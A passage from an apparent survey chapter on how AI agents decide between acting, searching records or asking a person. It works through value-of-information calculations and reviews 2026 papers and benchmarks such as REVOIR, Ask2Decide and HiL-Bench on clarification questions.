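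Repair has drawbacks too. StateAuditor adds about five seconds to a typical response. The full version also rewrote 80 per cent of responses when nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question to the user, and graders judged more than half of these questions unnecessary. A version that made corrections but never asked questions rewrote only 3 per cent of responses in these cases and scored 72.3 per cent on STALE, 1.3 points below the full version.

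## Choosing between acting, searching and asking a person

An agent that isn't sure whether to delete a volume can act on what it already believes, look for the answer itself, or ask someone who knows. A search takes the agent's time and may find nothing. A person often knows the answer, but each question takes some of their attention, and several agents may need it at the same time.

Suppose the agent can query the earlier monitoring service, which is right 90 per cent of the time, at a cost of 1. It can also ask the volume's owner, who is always right, at a cost of 3. At a credence of 0.95, its plans compare as follows:

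| Plan | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 4.5 |
| Ask the owner | 6.5 |
| Query the service | 7.05 |
| Query the service, then ask the owner only if the answer is "in use" | 7.58 |

The last plan is best because the agent interrupts the owner only 14 per cent of the time, when the service answers "in use". The agent's credence is then 0.68, and the owner's answer is worth 6.8. After "unused", the owner's answer would be worth only about 0.6. If the owner's attention were worth less than about 1.7, the agent should ask the owner without consulting the service. If it were worth more than about 6.8, the agent should rely on the service alone.

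### Rules for deciding when to ask

An agent that always asks doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be right, how good or bad each outcome would be, or how much a question would burden the user. This policy suits jobs where mistakes are serious and the person has plenty of time to answer. Asking a fixed number of questions makes the burden on the user predictable, but a user who has described the job fully gets as many questions as one who has barely described it. A designer can also tell the model to ask when it needs to, which makes the decision depend on the model's own estimate of its certainty.

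A confidence threshold turns that sense into a number. The agent keeps asking until its confidence in its best option reaches, say, 90 per cent. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes a proof of when such a rule is right. Suppose every mistake loses 1, asking costs κ, and the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the truth is. If the agent's probability of being wrong is e, acting now loses e on average, while asking and following the answer loses κ + ε. The agent should therefore ask when

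e > κ + ε

If asking costs 0.1 and 5 per cent of answers are wrong, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 85 per cent.

The proof requires all mistakes to be equally bad. With the storage volume, if asking for a perfect answer reduces the payoff by 2, the agent should ask at any credence between 0.20 and 0.98. With a temporary file, where the gain is still 10 but a wrong deletion loses only 1, it should never ask, because even a perfect answer is worth at most 0.91. No single threshold suits both cases. A threshold can also keep an agent asking when nobody knows the answer, because it doesn't depend on whether a question will help.

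Other methods choose questions by information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that asks a follow-up question when a command fails for lack of information, and values the question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. This method doesn't require payoffs, and it works well if every part of the goal matters about equally. Otherwise it can favor a question whose answer matters little, as in the earlier example, where asking which of eight teams had created the volume removed the most uncertainty.

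Calculating the value of information requires the most inputs: credences, payoffs, likely answers and the downsides of asking. These are difficult to get, but with them one rule covers the volume, the temporary file and the question nobody can answer, and the designer doesn't have to tune it for each.

### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get most of the inputs from the language model itself. Their agent works as follows:

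1. It starts with a list of possibilities, such as fifteen diseases that a patient might have, and the model gives a probability for each.
2. The model proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, usually yes or no.
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply if each possibility were true. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each reply.
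4. The model re-estimates its probabilities as if it had received each reply.
5. The agent works out the value of each question as in the earlier procedure and subtracts its cost. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it, updates on the real reply and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The important change from that procedure is that in step 4 the model makes a new estimate instead of conditionalizing, so its later credences may not average to its present one. If they don't, Good's theorem no longer applies, and the calculated value of a question can be too high or too low.

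Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: identifying one of 100 animals, diagnosing a patient, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from an incomplete description. The table gives GPT-4.1's results on the first two, where a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. The scores match a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalty for asking questions.

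| Rule | Animals right (questions) | Diagnoses right (questions) | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1% (0) | 6% (0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides | 68% (17.8) | 53% (6.3) | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| 90% confidence | 59% (8.5) | 65% (6.5) | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Fixed, 10 questions | 60% (10) | 78% (10) | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Fixed, 20 for animals and 10 for diagnoses | 87% (20) | 78% (10) | 14.40 | 6.00 |
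| Value of information | 76% (11.8) | 78% (8.1) | 14.14 | 9.07 |

(The accuracies and question counts in the last row come from the run at a cost of 0.01.)

At the lower cost per question, the value-of-information method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, as expected when questions are nearly free. But that policy's score fell to 6.00 when questions cost 0.05, and a designer would have had to notice the change and choose a new number of questions, whereas the value-of-information method only needed the new cost.

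Two games show how this agent takes the stakes into account. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55 per cent confidence, because another question was worth no more than the 0.05 deducted for asking it. An agent that stops only at 90 per cent confidence would have gone on to the seventeenth question. In the medical game, the threshold agent reached 90 per cent after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. Another question was still worth 0.70 then, so the value-of-information agent continued and correctly diagnosed constipation after thirteen questions.

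Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though they seem to count near misses, such as 14.14 against 14.40, as matches. In the shopping task at the higher cost, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the method and 0.54 without asking anything. The largest reported gain was 1.36 points, for Gemini on the guessing games at a cost of 0.05, but the fuller results for the same model, games and cost show a gain of only 0.26.

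When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty further, to 0.10 per question, Gemini's agent scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a 50 per cent confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that asks nothing, because it asks only when it estimates that the answer is worth more than the penalty. The model therefore probably overestimated the value of the answers.

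### When the user can correct the result

An agent can sometimes learn what it needs by acting and letting the user correct it. Suppose a user asks for a report on storage costs, and the agent is 70 per cent confident that they want it broken down by team rather than by region. The right report is worth 10, and asking first reduces that to 9. If the agent writes the report by team without asking, there is a 30 per cent chance that the user will have to read the wrong report and explain what they wanted. If that reduces the value by 2, acting first is worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If it reduces the value by 4, acting first is worth only 8.8, and the agent should ask.

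In general, the agent should ask before acting only if the trouble of asking is less than the trouble of a later correction multiplied by the probability of needing one. An agent that overlooks the option of correcting its work later will ask too many questions about things that are easy to change.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method built on this comparison. It treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which an agent serves a person's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. The agent writes down several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions, much as Dong and colleagues' agent does. If the user will be able to respond to the result, the agent also simulates their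 correction and how much better its second attempt would be.

To save computation, the agent approximates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of its best guess. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate is 30 per cent.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. A second language model played the user. The table compares REVOIR with a version that maximizes information gain instead, using Llama-3.1-8B and the most generous allowance for long messages.

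| Method | Can the user correct? | Questions | Corrections | Answer quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | No | 5.6 | – | 0.553 |
| REVOIR | Yes | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | No | 9.1 | – | 0.536 |
| Information gain | Yes | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |

When the user could correct the agent, REVOIR asked half as many questions and took up less of the user's time overall. The information-gain agent asked almost as many questions as before, and the user had to correct it as well. With the smallest message allowance, though, REVOIR's combined questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. The quality scores cover a narrow range, from 0.495 for answering at once to 0.619 for an agent that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words. When the user couldn't make corrections, sampling twenty replies and taking a majority vote on whether to ask scored 0.564, a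 little above REVOIR, but used more than three times as many tokens.

The second test was ADAPT, in which a simulated household robot makes breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The user couldn't correct the robot, so the results don't cover the part of the method that involves corrections. The figures below are for the group of simulated users that the fine-tuned model was trained on.

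| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For new users, REVOIR with examples satisfied 56.0 per cent of preferences and the fine-tuned model satisfied 42.9 per cent. The examples were other users' full preference profiles, included in the agent's prompt when it guessed what a new user might like. REVOIR satisfied about 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions.

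The decision rule explains only part of REVOIR's performance, because an agent that can't represent what it is unsure about will have trouble working out what to ask. REVOIR did this well without examples only when it kept a separate probability for each preference. When it compared whole sets of preferences, it satisfied between 33 and 36 per cent of preferences, no better than an ordinary reasoning agent that asked about as many questions.

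### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models tended to ask fewer questions about gaps in their instructions when they reasoned for longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort as an agent that reasons in text before each step and has no explicit rule for asking. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when it could expect corrections.

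Their explanation is that these models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer and don't consider whether asking a question would help. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but its results do mean that a designer can't fix an agent that asks too few questions just by letting it think for longer.

But asking less isn't always a mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered without asking by covering every likely meaning. For *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four productions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, though the grading didn't penalize length or irrelevant information. Covering every meaning is a sensible way to answer a question about films, but it doesn't work when an agent has to choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting a volume or keeping it.

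### When to stop searching

Neither method treats the agent's own search for the answer as a separate option. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models that choice. The agent lacks a fact it needs to finish a task, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. The fact may be in old records, or only the manager may know it.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because it is evidence that the fact isn't there. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

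q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they miss it.

Wang and colleagues divide time into periods. Each period of delay has a cost w, and each search a cost c. The person pays κ when a notification interrupts them and η when they answer. They are available in any given period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. Once the agent has asked, and has no other work to do, it should search while the person is away if

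q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search spares the person from answering and ends the wait. In Wang and colleagues' example, w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so the sum in brackets is 3.

| Failed searches | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving from searching while waiting | Ask now if a notification costs no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 21.4% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
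| 2 | 13.6% | 0.41 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | 46.1 |

When the agent should ask depends on how much the notification would bother the person. If the notification penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. At 8, it should ask after three failed searches, and at 60, after six. Once it has asked, it should stop searching after five failures in total, because the expected saving from another search is then below the search penalty of 0.1. At 60, it has already passed that limit when it asks, so it shouldn't search again. The sixth search is still worthwhile before asking because finding the fact would avoid the notification.

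### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that having other useful work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask a person earlier.

In their example, the fact has a 0.5 probability of being in the records, and one search shows whether it is there. A search costs 0.1, and a notification, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1. The person is available half the time. The agent can ask first and search only if the person is away, or it can search first and ask only if the search fails. The table gives the average total cost of each outcome, for an agent with nothing else to do and for one with enough other work to fill a period.

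| First step | Outcome | Probability | Cost, no other work | Cost, other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Person answers at once | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask | Person away, search succeeds | 0.25 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Ask | Person away, search fails | 0.25 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| | **Average** | | **3.30** | **3.55** |
| Search | Search succeeds | 0.50 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Search | Search fails | 0.50 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
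| | **Average** | | **3.10** | **3.60** |

The idle agent should search first, at 3.10, while the busy agent should ask first, at 3.55. The agent can work while a person answers but not while it searches, so having other work adds a period of delay only when a search succeeds, which happens half the time if the agent searches first and a quarter of the time if it asks first. Asking first is better for the busy agent by only 0.05, but the effect also appears beyond this example. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the optimal number of human answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they examined.

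The busy agent's plan also depends on being able to withdraw a question. If it had to stop searching after asking, asking first would have a total cost of 4.0, and the agent should search first. The option to withdraw lowers the total cost but raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention. In the storage volume example, an agent with forty other volumes to review should message the owner early, continue with the other volumes, and withdraw the message if it finds the answer in the deployment records.

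### Several agents sharing one person

A question worth asking for one task may delay a more important one. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three blocked tasks and a person who can answer one question per period. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search of the records has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 per period, and a search has a 10 per cent chance of success. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5 per period, and its answer cannot be found in the records.

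If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because the total cost is then 6.10 rather than 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, which gives a total cost of 7.36 rather than 7.65. A will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. Adding C reverses the best order of A and B without changing either of them, so no score calculated from each task alone can always rank the questions correctly.

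An exact solution that covers every task at once quickly becomes too large to compute. Wang and colleagues' approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, calculates the extra penalty from each pair of tasks sharing a person. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two blocked tasks that only the person can resolve have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period. The task with the lower penalty waits two more periods on average, so sharing adds 2. The policy estimates the total future penalty by adding the penalty for each task alone to the sharing penalty for every pair, then chooses the next step with the lowest expected total.

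Wang and colleagues compared several policies with the true optimum on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average excess cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Treat each task as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

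Most of the improvement comes from weighing search, work and questions properly for each task. Accounting for sharing adds little with four tasks, but more as the queue grows. In a separate set of simulations, it cut costs by 2.3 per cent with four tasks and 12.1 per cent with 48.

The case study used real language-model agents, running gpt-6.1-sol, to choose suppliers. Each agent had to extract quotes, calculate costs and get the latest acceptable delivery date, either from a packet of documents or from a scripted manager. The agents made no errors in these steps. They recognized all 91 packets that contained the answer and rejected all 276 that didn't.

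The policies differed most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time. When a search cost 1.5, it had a 24 per cent chance of saving an agent about 4.6 in waiting and interruption, an average saving of about 1.1, so an agent considering only its own task would never search. But a successful search also freed the manager for the other three agents. The pairwise policy searched 3.6 times per set of four tasks, sent 3.0 questions instead of 4.0, and saved 11.2 per cent on average. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten sets of tasks and had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, though the model predicted a similar 9.4 per cent.

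When the manager was always available and searches were just as expensive, the pairwise policy did the same as always asking. Searching once before asking cost almost twice as much (25.3 compared with 13.4). "Check the records before you bother anyone" can therefore be bad advice if the person is available and the records are slow to search.

### What an interruption costs

All these calculations require a penalty for asking, which designers have so far set by hand. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In their question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty to a message up to a set number of words, then raise it to 1 at twice that number. Wang and colleagues penalize the notification and the answer separately, so a question that the agent withdraws in time carries a smaller penalty than one the person has to answer.

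*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores the burden of each question from 1 to 3 units. Every question starts at 1, and a language model, whose scoring people have checked, adds up to 1 if the question was unlikely to be useful and up to 1 if it is hard to read. The penalty for being hard to read fits easily into a value-of-information calculation, but the penalty for being unlikely to be useful would count the same fault twice, because such a question already has a low value.

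The designer still has to express the cost of a person's attention in the task's units. If 10 units represent $10 of saved storage, two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour comes to 3 units, not counting the time they need to get back to their work. An agent with the wrong figure will ask too rarely or too often. Suppose the true cost is 3 and the owner's answer would settle the question. An agent that believes the cost is 6 will delete the volume at a credence of 0.95 without asking, giving up 2 in expected utility. One that believes the cost is 0.5 will interrupt the owner at a credence of 0.99, when the answer is worth only 1.

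Asking a person is also easier at some times of day than at others. People tend to check in, answer several questions and leave, so an agent should have its questions ready for the start of each session. Wang and colleagues instead assume that a person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the period before.

### Where the estimates can fail

In Dong and colleagues' method and in REVOIR, the model choosing what to do also estimates its own uncertainty, what the user might say, and how useful that would be. An overconfident model will undervalue the questions that could correct it. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diagnoses, where the stakes were ten times as high.

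The agent also estimates a question's value using only the possibilities it has considered. REVOIR used five guesses in the question-answering test. An agent that considers only "unused" and "in use" might never ask whether the company is legally required to keep the data.

Simulated users are another source of error, both in the agent's planning and in the experiments that test it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge whether answers would have satisfied them, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. A simulated user that rejects too many answers makes questions and corrections look more necessary than they are. In another test, the simulated user ignored a fifth of the agent's questions and gave replies such as "go with your best guess", which the agent's planning hadn't allowed for. REVOIR still did at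 least as well as the other methods.

Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and that answers and successful searches are always correct. When they gave the pairwise policy wrong probabilities, it stayed within 0.74 per cent of the optimum on average but was up to 10.3 per cent worse in individual cases. Their agents never act on a guess. Cheng and colleagues tested a household agent that chose among guessing, looking and asking, but it could recover from every mistake.

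None of these experiments included an act that did lasting damage. In Dong and colleagues' games, a wrong diagnosis scored 0, the same as no diagnosis, and nobody received the wrong treatment. If a designer scored the storage volume that way, with 10 for deleting an unused volume and 0 for everything else, deletion would never score lower than leaving the volume alone. The owner's answer would have a value of 0 at any credence, and the agent would always delete. With the true loss of 100 for deleting a volume in use, the answer has a value of 5 at a credence of 0.95.

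Likewise, an agent that has learned to act first because users can easily correct its mistakes must not do so when a command cannot be undone, because a mistake would then incur the full loss of 100.

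## Testing whether an agent asks when it should

A tester can't tell whether an agent asks well by counting its questions. An agent about to delete a storage volume might ask who created it, how large it is and which team pays for it, but not whether anything uses it. Another agent might learn from the deployment records that nothing uses the volume and delete it without asking anything. The first agent asked three more questions but took the bigger risk. To score an agent's questions, a tester has to know which missing facts would change its decision.

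### Ask2Decide

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark called Ask2Decide around this idea. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending candy, and each task involves three roles:

- The agent is the language model under test. It gets a short request and some records that are incomplete or out of date. It can ask questions, run an optimization program and submit a plan.
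- The operator, who may be a person or a simulation, knows several facts that the records lack and can send up to 15 messages.
- The judge checks every plan against the true facts and never shows the agent the result.

In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but today's deadline is 10:00. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can learn the new deadline by asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not by asking "Any other constraints?" If the operator rejects a plan, the agent may revise it up to twice. The main score is for the first plan, because after a rejection the agent knows something is wrong even if it never asked.

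### The regret of leaving a fact unknown

Tang and colleagues score each plan by its loss, which is its regret as a share of the best plan's value. When the aim is to minimize cost,

loss = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost

up to a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody could carry out, for example because it uses a vehicle that has broken down, also has a loss of 1.

To find out how much a hidden fact matters, a solver compares the problem with and without it. An agent that doesn't know which version it faces has to pick one plan for both. The regret of leaving the fact unknown is the loss of the safest plan, meaning the one whose worse result is least bad:

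Δ = min over plans x of max {loss of x without the fact, loss of x with it}

Leaving the storage volume alone is the safest plan. In the original units, it forgoes at most 10, so its regret is 10. The value of a perfect check was only 5 at a credence of 0.95, because that calculation also took into account that the volume was probably unused. Regret is easier to compute because it requires no credences, but it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. It is best used as an upper limit, since learning the fact can't be worth more than 10 at any credence.

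A hidden fact can lower a company's best possible profit and still have no regret. In the candy task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers that profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at either price, so the agent would gain nothing by asking. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

The regret also depends on what else the agent knows, as with the two coins earlier. In the ride task, the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride is 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For vehicle 1's return time, it falls from 0.353 to 0.007. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either figure is above 0.

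They also add control facts, which have the same form as relevant facts but concern a different object and don't change the best plan. In the ride task, the control fact is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant and control facts at the same rate, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the relevant ones.

### A worked example

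Suppose an agent has to choose a volume for a new backup. Volume A costs $100 a month, B costs $120 and C costs $150. The records list all three as available, but A and C are closed for maintenance.

Whether A is open is relevant to the agent's choice. Without knowing whether A is open, the agent's safest plan is B, which has a loss of 0.2 if A is open and 0 if it isn't, so the regret is 0.2. Whether C is open is a control with a regret of 0, because the agent should use A if it is open and B if it isn't, regardless of C.

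| Agent asks about | Questions | First plan | Loss | Relevant facts learned | Controls learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | A | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| C only | 1 | A | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| A only | 1 | B | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The second and third agents asked the same number of questions, but the second failed completely and the third found the best plan. The fourth agent's loss is no worse than the third's because Ask2Decide doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. An agent that asked nothing and chose B to be safe would also have a loss of 0, so the test records what each agent learned as well as how its plan turned out.

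An agent might also learn that A is closed and choose it anyway. To separate poor planning from poor questioning, Tang and colleagues run each task a second time and give the agent all the hidden facts at the start. Any loss in the second run comes from planning. The asking gap is the loss in the first run minus the loss in the second.

### How the models scored

Tang and colleagues tested four models on the full set of tasks. The table gives their average results.

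| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Loss of first plan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| First plans impossible to carry out | 81% | 79% | 98% | 58% |
| Loss when told everything | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Asking gap | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Relevant facts learned | 43% | 39% | 3% | 52% |
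| Controls learned | 38% | 32% | 0% | 41% |
| Loss of final plan | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Every model lost more through missing information than through poor planning. When it had all the facts, GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly, but when it had to ask for them, more than half of its first plans were impossible to carry out. DeepSeek had the smallest asking gap even though its first plans were worse than GPT-6.1 Sol's and Gemini's, because it also planned badly with complete information. A small gap is therefore good evidence of skilful questioning only if the model also plans well with complete information.

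The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than control facts. On 17 of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions on these tasks than on the smaller ones, 11.2 per task, but learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the control facts. Each model attempted each task only once, so these differences are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's overall figure of 52 per cent runs from 42 to 63.

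The controls may also make the agents' questions look worse than they were. The solver generally compares the value in the records with the true one, whereas an agent deciding whether to ask has to consider every answer it might get. Vehicle 2's return time of 10:40 didn't affect the best plan, but a return time of 9:30 might have, so it could have been sensible to ask. This weakens the comparison between relevant facts and controls, but it doesn't excuse the agents for missing between 48 and 97 per cent of the relevant facts.

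When an agent's plan is rejected, the agent can revise it and recover without having asked good questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after it revised its plans. An agent that deletes a storage volume gets no second chance, so for actions like that, the first plan is the right one to score.

Tang and colleagues also compared simulated operators with people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. In 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left out the correcting fact in 48 per cent of such replies and was used to produce the scores in the table. In a check on 24 tasks with DeepSeek, the first plan was impossible in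 16 with the realistic operator and 14 with the ordinary one, but in no more than 2 when either operator supplied all the facts at the start.

### Clarification in coding tasks

In planning tasks, a solver can calculate what each fact is worth, but tests of coding agents usually rely on people to remove information that the task requires. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), contains 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, each with three to five gaps made this way. To complete a task, an agent must fill every gap, which it can do only by asking a simulated person.

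Their main measure, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions fill, with precision, the share of its questions that are about a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so it scores only 14.5 per cent. The results for the software tasks were:

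| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most tasks, because unnecessary questions lower the score without stopping an agent from finishing. Ask-F1 also gives fixed weights to unnecessary questions and to missing information the agent fails to ask about. The right weights depend on how much each question bothers the person and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

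Many gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Claude filled 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it could read only the task description. A test that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss much of the skill.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests a pair of agents in which one watches for gaps in the instructions while the other edits the files. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 per cent of a set of coding tasks with details removed, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent that did both jobs. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the paper, the model solved 54.8 per cent when it couldn't ask and 70.4 per cent with full instructions, so the pair closed most of the gap between those two scores. Some of the gain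 may come from the second agent's extra computation.

The article also reports that the pair solved the same share of tasks with another model, Kimi K2.6, but with many more questions. Kimi asked on 87 per cent of tasks, with an average of 8.7 questions, while Claude asked on 69 per cent, with an average of 3.1 when it did ask. On the tasks where Claude didn't ask, it solved 76.9 per cent, about as many as an agent that couldn't ask (77.6 per cent).

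These tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. Trinh and colleagues avoided that set because models have memorized many of its problems, and a model that remembers a missing detail doesn't need to ask about it. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models often fail to ask necessary questions under both Edwards and Schuster's method and simple prompting, because both let the model decide whether to ask.

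How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software that runs it. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of asking and the estimated benefit from the answers both varied substantially between harnesses, so a result for a model in one harness may not apply to the same model in another.

Agents can also handle a gap without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. Counting only questions would group the last two together, even though a user can correct a stated assumption.

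### When the answer arrives

An answer helps less if the agent has already acted on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a detail from each task and supplying it at a set point, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. Each timing is a percentage of the steps an agent usually took with full instructions.

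| Benchmark and missing detail | Never told | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Told at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, data source | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, data source | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

In MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks using software tools, learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it at 70 per cent made no difference. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the goal shapes every later step, while a missing data source affects only some of them.

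They also conclude that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than no answer. But in their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, even an answer given 90 per cent of the way through helped. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences are weak evidence.

In a second experiment, three models could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3 per cent of sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent, though the two models may differ in other ways. The models that asked first did so about halfway through, on average, which Gulati and colleagues consider too late for questions about the goal. But these sessions used a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, on which learning the goal made no reliable difference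 at any of the five points, so the experiment can't show that asking earlier would have helped there.

### What deployment data can show

Developers can also observe how often agents ask in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed data from late 2025 and early 2026 on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

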